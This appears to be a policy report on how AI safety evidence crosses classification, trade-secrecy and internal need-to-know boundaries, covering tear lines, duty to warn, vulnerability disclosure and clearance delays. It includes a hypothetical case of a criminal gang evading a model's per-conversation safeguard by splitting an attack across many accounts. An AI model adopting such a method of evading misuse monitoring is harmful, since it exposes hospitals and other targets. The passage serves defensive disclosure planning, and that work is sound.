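# Moving safety-critical information across classification and confidentiality boundaries in AI development

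## Who holds safety evidence, and what keeps it from those who need it

Developers are the companies that train frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and they test the safeguards meant to withhold such help. Government bodies, contractors and research groups run tests too. A safety finding is a result that bears on whether a model can cause serious harm or whether a safeguard works. The people who obtain a safety finding are often not the people who have to act on it, and a legal, contractual or internal rule may stop them from sharing it. Such a rule is called a boundary. The boundaries that matter most for AI are national security classification, trade secrecy and companies' need-to-know rules for their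 own staff.

Even when a safety finding is public, outsiders may have to take part of the evidence on trust. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released results from 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on them and found that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Scale withholds the questions because models learn from widely distributed tests, which makes their scores much less meaningful.

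Most of the evidence originates with developers, who have the models, the usage logs and the unpublished results. Governments now test models as well, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case when it argues that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. Governments hold less evidence than developers, but theirs is decisive on some questions, including what it takes to build a weapon, which intrusion methods work and what foreign intelligence services are doing.

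### Classification

A government classifies information, restricting it by law, because disclosure would damage national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that US presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, with Congress legislating on particular aspects. The main text is Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which allows an official to classify information only if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do and the information falls into one of eight categories. These include weapons of mass destruction, intelligence methods, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, which cover much of what a government would want to test an AI model on. The information must also belong to the US government, be under its control, or be produced by or for it.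 A developer that independently discovers that its model can write a working cyberattack therefore does not hold classified information merely because the discovery is alarming.

Officials classify information at one of three levels: Confidential if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Britain's tiers are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

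A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. To get access, the person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for satellite work isn't entitled to see a Top Secret assessment of an AI model's hacking skills. For information under exceptional threat, a few senior officials can create special access programmes, which set stricter conditions for access and keep the number of people who have it small.

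Classification also restricts where information may be held. Staff may not take it off official premises without authorisation, and agencies must keep it on computer systems that shut out unauthorised people. In practice, agencies keep it in guarded rooms where phones aren't allowed and on networks with no connection to the public internet. This complicates AI testing because frontier models normally run in commercial data centres. A tester with classified questions needs either a copy of the model inside a classified network or a version of the questions with the secrets removed.

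Classification often guards against real harm. A public account of which step in a weapon design a model got right would help a weapon builder, and an assessment that draws on an intercepted message can expose the interception. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Authorised holders who think a classification is improper may challenge it and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. A developer with no access to a classified finding about its own model is not an authorised holder, and may not know the finding exists.

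### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate and stricter law. According to *Security Classification of Information*, Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the tight controls of the wartime Manhattan Project. The category now rests on the 1954 act, which gives the Department of Energy authority over Restricted Data across the government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

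The department's current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10*, define Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium);
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category.

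Information is ordinarily classified only when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data needs no such decision, which is why people call it "born secret". The rules presume that new information fitting the definition is Restricted Data until the department's director of classification has made a determination. They apply to anyone, including a corporation, who generates information that might qualify. Ordinary secrets also carry a declassification date, which is ten years ahead by default and, with few exceptions, no more than 25, whereas the nuclear rules prohibit automatic declassification.

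A developer that asked its model for a nuclear bomb design and got a good one could therefore, in principle, hold Restricted Data that no official had ever seen. Quite possibly nobody at the company could tell, because judging the design requires classified knowledge.

### Trade secrecy

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 uses essentially this test, but also requires that others cannot readily work the information out by proper means. British and EU law are similar. No office grants or registers trade secrets, and protection lasts only as long as the secrecy does. Trade secret law does not prohibit a rival from developing the same method independently.

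A developer's obvious trade secrets are its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its training methods and its data. Evidence about safety can also be a trade secret. A table of test scores for an unreleased model shows competitors what is coming, and a full description of a safeguard may reveal how the developer built it. Secrecy protects the developer's investment, but it also provides some security, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and an attacker who knows how a filter works can get round it more easily.

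Non-disclosure agreements are common in AI development in large part because trade secret law requires a company to take reasonable steps to protect its secrets. A developer that showed an unreleased model to outside testers without a contract would risk a court later finding that it had not protected its secret. In the agreement, the tester promises to use the information only for a stated purpose and to share it with nobody else, or only with named people. The agreement may also give the developer a say over what the tester publishes, including safety findings.

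The important difference between trade secrecy and classification is who can lift the restriction. The owner of a trade secret can share it on whatever terms it likes, but nobody outside government can decide to share classified information, however urgent the reason seems to them.

### Need-to-know inside companies

Developers also restrict information among their own staff. They may let only a few engineers access model weights, tell only the people working on an unreleased model that it exists, and share the details of a security incident only with the team handling it. These rules follow the need-to-know principle used in government, but management writes them, can change them at will, and enforces them through employment contracts.

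Company access lists limit what a single bribed employee, stolen laptop or hijacked account can give away, which is a serious concern for a company holding model weights that foreign governments want. But nobody can be sure in advance who needs to know. A researcher who would have understood a strange test result may not be on the list for that project, and the executive who approves a release may get a summary that omits the result. Government secrecy comes with a formal procedure for challenging it, but by default there is no such right to challenge a company's access list. Whistleblower law, where it applies, protects people who give warnings but doesn't entitle anyone to be added to the list.

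### The main flows

Safety evidence has to cross these boundaries in several directions, and the obstacle depends on who holds it.

| Flow | What is held | Who needs it | For what decision | Main boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to developer | Classified findings that a model gives dangerous help; intelligence about misuse or theft | The developer's safety and security teams | Whether to delay a release, retrain the model or tighten safeguards | Classification |
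| Classified user to developer | Failures that military or intelligence staff see when they use a model on secret networks | The developer's engineers | Whether the fault needs a fix, and whether other customers have it too | Classification |
| Developer to evaluator or regulator | Unreleased models, safeguard designs, internal test results, incident records | AI security institutes, outside auditors, regulators | Whether the developer's safety claims hold, and whether to intervene | Trade secrecy |
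| Government to government | Test results, test methods, access to models | Allied governments and their institutes | Whether to warn domestic users, restrict a model or run further tests | Classification, and conditions set by the supplier |
| Company to company | Attacks on safeguards, signs of misuse, near-accidents | Rival developers' security teams | Whether their own models have the same weakness | Trade secrecy |
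| Staff to management or the outside | Unwelcome test results, doubts about a safeguard, signs of concealment | Executives, boards, regulators, sometimes the public | Whether to investigate, stop or disclose | Internal need-to-know and non-disclosure agreements |

A developer can choose to show an evaluator its internal results. An analyst who sees a model fail on a classified network cannot make that choice, even if the failure is an ordinary software fault and the only secret thing about it is where it happened.

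### The AI security institutes

An AI security institute is a government body that tests frontier models. The British and American institutes receive evidence in some of these flows and hold it in others.

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that the new name, AI Security Institute, which he had announced on 14 February 2025, reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A written statement to the UK Parliament presented the name as a better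 description of what staff had always done, and noted that their work does not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the science department and has over 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to make companies hand over models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a weakness that showed in autumn 2026, when it went 17 days without early access to new American models.

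The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, NIST described the institute's reform into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would newly serve as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after the "super intelligence" executive order reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it now makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and coordinates with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

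ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The same report says that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its assessments of how safely particular systems performed, and that the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. NIST still lists new guidance from the centre, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. But general guidance is a poor substitute for results about a named model, and a developer's evidence can reach the government without reaching anyone else.

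### Several boundaries at once

A test of a model's nuclear capability can involve both classified information and trade secrets. The government's specialists know which questions are worth asking and which answers would be right, and much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. The developer supplies the model, which may be unreleased and therefore a trade secret. The developer may also have removed the safeguards so that the specialists can see what the model can do without them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

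The record of such a test contains both sides' secrets. The questions reveal what the specialists think matters. The model's correct answers may be Restricted Data, in which case the developer's uncleared staff are not allowed to read them. The specialists' marking is also sensitive, because confirming that an answer is right reveals a fact about weapons. The non-disclosure agreement may also stop the specialists from describing the model to colleagues in another agency, even if those colleagues hold every necessary clearance.

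Anyone who reads the full record must satisfy all the rules that apply to it, so the number of eligible readers falls quickly as rules are added. Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff, of whom one in ten has the right clearance and one in five is on the internal list for the unreleased model. If the two groups overlap only by chance, about four people can read the record. They may not include anyone who can retrain the model or postpone its release.

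Whether a cyber test result is secret depends on where the finding came from, unlike nuclear information, which is secret from the start, whoever produces it. If the developer's own staff find that a model can break into a certain kind of system, they can normally tell anyone they like, subject to company rules. If an agency finds the same thing using an undisclosed software flaw or one of its own intrusion methods, the result may be classified, and the developer may hear nothing or only a vague warning. The flaw may also be in a third company's product, and that company has its own reasons for keeping it quiet.

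Obama's order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that the separate items do not and meets the ordinary standards for classification. For example, a government evaluator could ask a model a hundred public questions and find that the full table of results is classified because it shows exactly where the model is strong enough to help an attacker. The developer would want the same table in order to repair the safeguard.

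## Deciding how much has to be disclosed

The holder of a safety finding can usually share part of the record without sharing all of it. Most records contain more than the recipient needs, and the secret is often how someone learned a fact. For example, an agency can tell a developer that a safeguard fails and needs repair without revealing which foreign group it was watching when it found out.

A workable procedure has five steps:

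1. Name the decision the recipient has to make, such as whether to postpone a release, and when they have to make it.
2. Find the least detail that would support that decision.
3. Remove anything that would reveal the source of the finding or the methods behind it.
4. Check what a reader could infer by combining the remaining text with earlier releases and public facts.
5. Ask whether the recipient can verify what is left. If not, add detail, or find somebody who may see the full record and can check it for them.

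US intelligence directives contain versions of most of these steps, though not as a single checklist. It helps to start with the decision, because an official who starts by deleting secrets may end up with text that doesn't support any decision. For example, "Your model may pose elevated risks in some domains" would pass any security review but would be useless to an engineer.

### Four levels of detail

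A disclosure can be made at four levels of detail, each adding to the one before: a warning, a conclusion with its severity and confidence, the type of method involved, and the reproducible evidence. A hypothetical case shows what each level is useful for.

Suppose an agency intercepts a foreign criminal gang's messages and learns that the gang is using a developer's model, Heron, to break into hospital computer networks. Heron's safeguard checks each conversation and blocks any that looks like an attack. The gang gets round it by dividing the work among many accounts, so each conversation looks harmless. Agency staff try the same approach, and Heron helps them in 14 of 20 attempts. The agency's record contains three secrets: the interception, the gang's identity, and a flaw in hospital software that the software's maker doesn't know about.

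| Level of detail | What the agency tells the developer | What the developer can do | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | Heron's protection against cyber misuse has a serious weakness. | Keep logs for longer, put a team on call, rerun its own tests, shelve any plan to loosen the safeguard | Tell which weakness the agency means, or whether it justifies withdrawing the model |
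| Conclusion with severity and confidence | Heron gives criminals substantial help in breaking into hospital networks. The harm could be severe. Confidence is high, because agency staff reproduced the result. | Suspend Heron's cyber features, or limit them to customers whose identity it has checked | Repair the safeguard, except by guesswork |
| Type of method | Users divide an attack among many accounts, so that no single conversation looks suspicious. | Search its logs for linked accounts, test the method itself, build a filter that looks across accounts, check its other models | Be sure that its repair stops the attack the agency saw |
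| Reproducible evidence | The prompts, Heron's replies, the settings, the marking scheme and the score of 14 in 20 | Run the same test before and after the repair, and show outsiders the difference | Learn how the agency found out, which it doesn't need to know |

The most useful addition here is a sentence describing the type of method, because it lets the developer investigate a claim that it could previously only accept or ignore. Disclosing this also carries little risk for the agency in this case, since many people could think of spreading work across accounts. The risk would be much higher if only one gang used the method, because the gang would then learn from a leak that somebody was reading its messages.

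Agency staff could give the developer reproducible evidence without disclosing the original. They could repeat the attack on a practice network, using an old software flaw that the maker has already fixed, and share the transcript of that attack. The transcript would contain none of the three secrets, but an official would still have to confirm this before releasing it.

The developer's response can also give the source away. If the developer closed all the gang's accounts the morning after the warning, the gang would have good reason to suspect an interception. The agency might ask the developer to put the repair into a routine update instead, which would protect the source but leave hospitals exposed for longer.

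### What readers can infer from several releases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information causes harm or helps someone cause it. Reviewers usually look for such hazards one document at a time, but a reader can also create one by combining documents that are harmless on their own.

Suppose an institute reports that a model answered 62 of 100 weapons questions correctly, then withdraws one question and corrects the score to 61 of 99. Anyone who knows which question it withdrew can work out that the model answered that question correctly. If they can get the model to repeat its answer, they will know that the answer is true. Reporting "more than half" both times would have prevented this, but it would also have given the developer a less precise measure of its model.

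An agency can also reveal information by saying nothing. If it notifies every developer whose model passed a test, the developers that hear nothing can guess that theirs failed. Under Obama's order, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has certain records if their existence is classified. This protects the secret only if the agency gives the same answer when it has no such records.

The order's rule on compilations does little to stop a reader from assembling one from separate releases. As a precaution, one person can log every release about a finding and compare each new text with the log. That person should treat all recipients at one company as one reader, because they will talk to each other. No reviewer can check a text against everything already public, though, and outsiders can now use AI models to search and combine far more of it than before.

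### Tear lines

Intelligence agencies have a standard way of producing a shareable version of a secret report. The writer adds a "tear line" and, below it, text that can be passed on at a lower classification. US agencies also call this text a tear line. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, signed in September 2012 and issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. The text must give the substance of the report without identifying sources, methods or operational details, and its facts and judgments must be consistent with the original. Writers may leave out several kinds of material, including covert action, counterintelligence and information that a foreign government supplied under restrictions.

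Reports about threats must generally carry a tear line. The directive includes reports under originator control, which recipients may not pass on without the supplier's consent, but exempts some products, such as the president's daily brief. If a report has no tear line, or one that says too little, another agency can ask for one. The request must state the intended use and the recipients, which amounts to naming the decision first, and it may propose wording. The agency that wrote the report generally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the country's infrastructure. It must justify a refusal, and the requesting agency can appeal to the head of the agency that refused and, through its own head, to the Director of National Intelligence.

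When raw information identifies specific Americans, targets or places in the United States, or methods of attack, it has to go out in unclassified form before anyone has evaluated it. The writer must label the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible", and the agency must tell recipients if its view of the source changes.

Much of this would suit a finding about an AI model, especially the deadlines and the duty to update recipients. But the procedure is for requests between intelligence agencies, so a developer would need one of them to ask on its behalf. A planned model release also might not count as an imminent threat, and the answer could then take a week and arrive after the release decision had been made.

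### The duty to warn

Directive 209 governs how agencies write a shareable warning, and Directive 191, from July 2015, sets out when they must give one. *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) quotes the main terms of Directive 191. An agency that obtains credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The victim may be a foreigner, and the target may be a building or a business.

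The exceptions are wide. Agencies may stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger their staff, sources, methods or operations, if the victim already knows of the threat, or if they have reason to believe that the victim is a terrorist, drug trafficker or violent criminal. They may also deliver the warning anonymously. In 1995, according to the same article, a CIA team in northern Iraq had to warn an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards meant to kill him. The men went to his door heavily armed and said they were from the State Department.

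In practice, agencies combine the duty with tear lines. The Department of Homeland Security's *Duty to Warn* (2018), an internal instruction, includes producing tear lines among its procedures. The duty had no statutory basis in 2015, but Congress has since legislated on it. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374* reproduces a provision that refers to the directive and requires agencies to inform the FBI director of warnings.

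Outsiders can hardly tell whether agencies comply with the duty to warn. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech litigation group, requested records on whether US agencies had known of the threat and warned him. The CIA, FBI, National Security Agency (NSA) and ODNI would neither confirm nor deny having any, and the State Department said it had none, according to the institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*.

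For AI, the larger problem is who gets the warning. In the Heron case, the duty might cover a hospital if the agency knew which one the gang meant to attack and thought patients would be harmed. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) raised its question within weeks of the directive's signing. The directive's focus on killing, injury and kidnapping excludes most cyberattacks. The quoted terms don't oblige the agency to tell Heron's developer, who is neither the victim nor the victim's protector. The duty probably doesn't cover a finding that a model could help some unknown person build a weapon next year, because the threat is not impending and has no specific target.

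### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to tell a company about a flaw in its product. When an agency discovers a software or hardware flaw that isn't publicly known, it submits the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests that different parts of government have in the outcome. Rob Joyce, then the president's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote in a November 2017 White House article that officials can either tell the maker, expecting it to repair the flaw, or temporarily restrict knowledge of the flaw so that agencies can use it for national security or law enforcement. He argued for sometimes keeping a flaw secret because certain very capable adversaries might otherwise operate undetected.

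The government published a charter for the process the same month. It gives the decision to a board drawn from departments with conflicting interests, including Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether a repair would reach users. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying or policing. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders each year. It can also choose an intermediate option, such as issuing advice on how to reduce the danger without describing the flaw, or informing the maker indirectly.

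Secrecy is risky even when the board's reasoning is sound, because somebody may steal the secret. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published intrusion tools taken from the NSA. A month later the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

In the Heron case, the flaw in the hospital software would clearly go to the board. The method of bypassing Heron's safeguard might not, because officials designed the process for conventional computer flaws. But both discoveries create the same conflict of interest. An agency that can monitor a gang through its use of Heron could no longer do so once the developer fixed the safeguard, so the agency that discovered the bypass shouldn't be the only one to decide on disclosure.

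### From "need to know" to "need to share", and the leaks

The 9/11 Commission's main criticism of the need-to-know rule was that it assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The commission found that the rule had failed in several ways. The NSA had information that would have helped to identify one of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi, in January 2000, but somebody had to ask for it and nobody did. In other cases, an agency sent information through a restricted channel, or somebody asked and the rules prevented an answer.

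It recommended that authors separate the facts from the sources and methods when they first write a report, and start with the most shareable version that is still meaningful. Anyone who needed more could ask, and the network would log the request. Later directives adopted part of this idea. ODNI's *ICD 208* (2008) encouraged agencies to consider writing the basic version at an ordinary level of classification, with notes telling cleared readers that a fuller one exists. Its successor, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), requires tear lines at the lowest classification that still protects the sources.

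Permission to share was not enough. In December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, although his father had warned US embassy officers in Nigeria that his son might have become radicalised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011), a Senate committee found that nobody had intended to restrict the relevant reports, but they didn't reach every CIA office that needed them, and some FBI analysts couldn't open them. The committee also found that analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which existed to combine such reports, failed to connect them.

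In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, a US soldier in Iraq, had downloaded from a secret network with 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department users. The State Department then stopped putting its cables on that network. ASIS International's *WikiLeaks Information Sharing Fallout* (2011) reported that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called the episode a "big yellow flag" and predicted a chilling effect on sharing. The Federation of American Scientists' *WikiLeaks Prompts Stronger Safeguards for Classified Info* reported that Obama signed an order in October 2011 setting up a task force on insider threats.

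The pattern repeated in 2023, when Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted secret reports on the chat service Discord. In a memo, the Department of Defense (2023) ordered measures that could include cutting or deleting distribution lists and allowing printing from its top-secret network only by exception. CNN (2023) reported that Teixeira's job required access to the kind of intelligence he leaked, but that his superiors had several times documented him looking at material he didn't need. In its review, the department warned against an "overcorrection" that would impede sharing, according to Federal News Network.

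Manning and Teixeira both had access to large collections of full reports. Their leaks are a strong argument against giving every developer's safety team standing access to a database of classified findings, but a much weaker one against sending a one-paragraph warning to two named people, since a leak would expose only that paragraph. The Detroit case also supports sending warnings to named people, because the report in that case was in a database and nobody was warned.

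### Whether a recipient can check a sanitised warning

A developer that receives a warning without its sources has to trust whoever sent it. The agency may have misread its own test, or an official may be exaggerating to put pressure on the company. Trust alone is a poor reason to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

When intelligence agencies withhold evidence, they usually describe it instead. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires enough information on sourcing for readers to judge its quality and scope. This helps, but the people who issue the warning also write the description, and the two credibility labels for raw threat reports are crude. "Potentially credible" means only that the agency has some basis for believing the source. An agency that issues a warning about a model should state separately how sure it is, what it bases that on,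 and how bad the harm could be.

A developer can check a warning about its own model by testing the model again, whereas most intelligence, such as a conversation a spy overheard, can't be rechecked this way. How much the developer learns from testing depends on how detailed the warning is. Suppose the developer thinks a bare warning is 80 per cent likely to be right, and that its engineers would find the weakness 60 per cent of the time if it exists. If they find nothing, the probability that the warning was right falls only to about 62 per cent, so the developer has learned little. If the agency also names the type of method, and this raises the engineers' chance of finding a real weakness to 95 per cent, then finding nothing would lower the probability to about 17 per cent. The developer could then reasonably go back to the agency and ask for more information.

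This reply fails where the developer can't judge the answers, as with nuclear weapons design, or where naming the method would reveal the secret. In those cases, someone with a clearance has to check the full record and vouch for the result, and the developer has to trust that person.

Even a warning that nobody can check may justify cheap and reversible steps. Keeping logs for an extra month costs little, and the logs may be irreplaceable if the warning is right. So the objection is strong when an agency demands an expensive response to a bare warning, but much weaker once the developer knows what to test.

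### Over-classification

The secrets in a record often don't deserve protection, although the procedure assumes they do. Over-classification means classifying information that doesn't meet the legal standard, or classifying it at a higher level than it needs. The 9/11 Commission explained that it persists because officials risk criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much but none for sharing too little, and nobody has to bear the long-term consequences of unnecessary secrecy.

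Nobody has a good measure of overclassification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, notes that the last government-wide counts are from 2017, after which the responsible office stopped reporting them because agencies' data were so poor. That year officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify something and 49 million derivative ones, in which a person reuses classified material and carries its marking forward. With more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, an unnecessary marking can be carried into many other documents. An analyst who summarises a secret test report for a developer is also making a derivative decision, and the summary stays secret unless the analyst leaves out everything that made the report secret.

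On paper, though, Obama's order favors less classification. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one. When only a small part of a document is classified, the author should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable. A government contractor who tests a model and gets a result that seems to need classification must protect the result and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. In an emergency that threatens life or the homeland, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearances. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and the information remains classified.

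The order bans classifying information to avoid embarrassment, hide inefficiency or administrative error, or delay the release of information that needs no protection. If an agency had bought Heron for its own staff and overlooked the weakness, it could not lawfully classify the finding to conceal that mistake. But it could classify the finding because it reveals a vulnerability in a system that matters to national security, and an outsider would struggle to show which motive had prevailed. The order protects authorised holders from retribution if they challenge the decision, but they have little to gain from a challenge. The Knight article proposes cash awards for staff whose challenges succeed and financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify.

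A similar ban applies to Restricted Data. *Classification prohibitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also bars officials from using the category to withhold information that bears solely on the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety. A finding about an AI model's nuclear knowledge would rarely qualify for this protection, because it would almost always bear on weapons too.

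## Testing models with cleared evaluators

A cleared evaluator is a person or organization with the security clearance to use classified knowledge when testing a model. Many safety tests don't need one, because chemists and hackers without clearances can learn a lot about what a model can do. A clearance matters when the useful questions or the right answers are secret, as in nuclear weapon design.

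Testing requires both classified knowledge and access to the unreleased model. The government can give the developer's staff security clearances, the developer can put a copy of the model on a classified network, cleared officials can test the model through the developer's own service, or both sides can use a cleared intermediary. The choice depends mostly on which side has to share its secrets and how widely.

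### Clearing the developer's staff

If a developer's own engineers have clearances, the developer can keep the model in-house and the agency can bring the classified information there. The company first needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that an organisation may handle classified information. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that the work requires classified access. The company then appoints a security officer, gets its top managers cleared, and builds an approved room if it wants to keep classified material on site. Engineers apply for personal clearances, and the agency briefs them once they are cleared.

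The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most of this system. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, so the procedure is well established. But the procedure developed around defence contractors, and it suits AI developers poorly in two respects.

Before granting a facility clearance, the government asks whether a foreign investor could use its stake to reach classified information or interfere with classified work. If the stake is small and carries no board seat, a board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to transfer its voting rights to US citizens approved by the government. AI developers raise very large sums, some of it from foreign sovereign wealth funds, and each new funding round can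 change the government's assessment. Companies have 30 days to report such changes. The Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) records that a speaker at a March 2026 meeting asked for a longer deadline because the details take time to compile.

The other is staff. Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. A foreigner with a rare skill can occasionally get a limited authorisation, but it stops at Secret and ordinarily excludes Restricted Data. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) acknowledged that the American AI industry depends substantially on immigrants, and Google DeepMind is based in London. The engineer best at getting a model to perform may therefore be someone the agency can't brief. A developer can partly work around this by having uncleared engineers build the test software on public questions and cleared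 colleagues run it on the secret ones.

Clearing a developer's own staff appeals to the developer because the government learns little about its trade secrets. The main risk is that classified information leaks inside the company. A cleared engineer who adjusts a safeguard after a briefing may reveal what the safeguard looks for to everyone who reviews the code. Clearing staff makes sense for a small permanent team that is set up well in advance and can also help with repairs, but it is not practical for a single test at short notice.

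### Why a clearance takes longer than the test

Getting a personal clearance involves three phases. During initiation, the applicant completes a long form and the employer submits it. During investigation, investigators check the applicant's history, and during adjudication, an official decides whether to grant the clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported the latest averages that DCSA gave to an industry committee. A first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes an average of 243 days: 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, with 21, 59 and 117 for the same phases.

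The 2024 memorandum gave the Department of Energy 30 days after receiving a model for an initial nuclear evaluation, which is a reasonable yardstick for a test before release. Suppose a developer supplies a model on 4 January 2027 and applies for clearances for two engineers the same day.

| Event | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Application starts | 4 January | 4 January |
| Investigation starts | 25 January | 24 January |
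| **Test window closes** | **3 February** | **3 February** |
| Adjudication starts | 25 March | 1 May |
| Decision | 20 July | 4 September |

When the window closes, the Top Secret applicant's background investigation has been running for ten days. To have that person ready on 4 January, the company would have had to start the clearance process on 6 May 2026, possibly before it had begun training the model. The calendar also assumes that the company already has a facility clearance. Joining an intelligence agency takes even longer. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, vetting takes 9 to 12 months on average, and an existing clearance may not shorten it.

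Some official figures are much lower because they cover less. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* reports 60 days for Top Secret investigations and 40 for Secret ones, but these figures cover only the investigation phase for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave totals of 227 and 156 days in March, also for the fastest 90 per cent, so the gap between these and the newer totals doesn't prove that the process has slowed by that much.

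None of these statistics is very reliable. GAO, Congress's audit office, found inaccurate or incomplete figures in the data used to oversee clearances, including a calculation error by DCSA. Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council had cut one quarter's Secret figure from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision. Errors of that size don't matter much here, because the process would have to be about eight times faster to complete a Top Secret clearance in 30 days.

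Faster background checks won't be enough either. DCSA says AI is reducing them from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Even if the investigation took no time, a Top Secret applicant would still wait 146 days for the other two phases.

One shortcut is for an agency to let somebody start work after a preliminary decision, while the investigation continues. But the government's target for most Top Secret-level cases is 45 days, and agencies have until the end of fiscal 2028 to meet it. The target for Secret-level cases is 25 days, which would leave five days for testing, and an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data. The better shortcut is to use people who already have clearances. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving a vetted person to a new organisation within the Department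 of War (the Defense Department) takes up to about two days.

Clearances can be delayed even when the process starts early. When government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, DCSA's industry office announced that it could not submit new investigation requests until Congress passed a budget, and that interim decisions would also be late. Agencies face clearance delays for their own testers too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which takes part in government AI testing, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

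### Moving the model onto a classified network

In this approach, the developer provides a copy of the model for an agency to test on a classified network, so the classified information doesn't have to leave it. The developer and the agency agree on who may use the copy and when the agency must delete it. Engineers install the model on approved machines, usually with help from a cloud company that already runs classified data centres, and check that it behaves as it does outside the network. Cleared specialists can then ask it anything they like and mark the answers on the same network.

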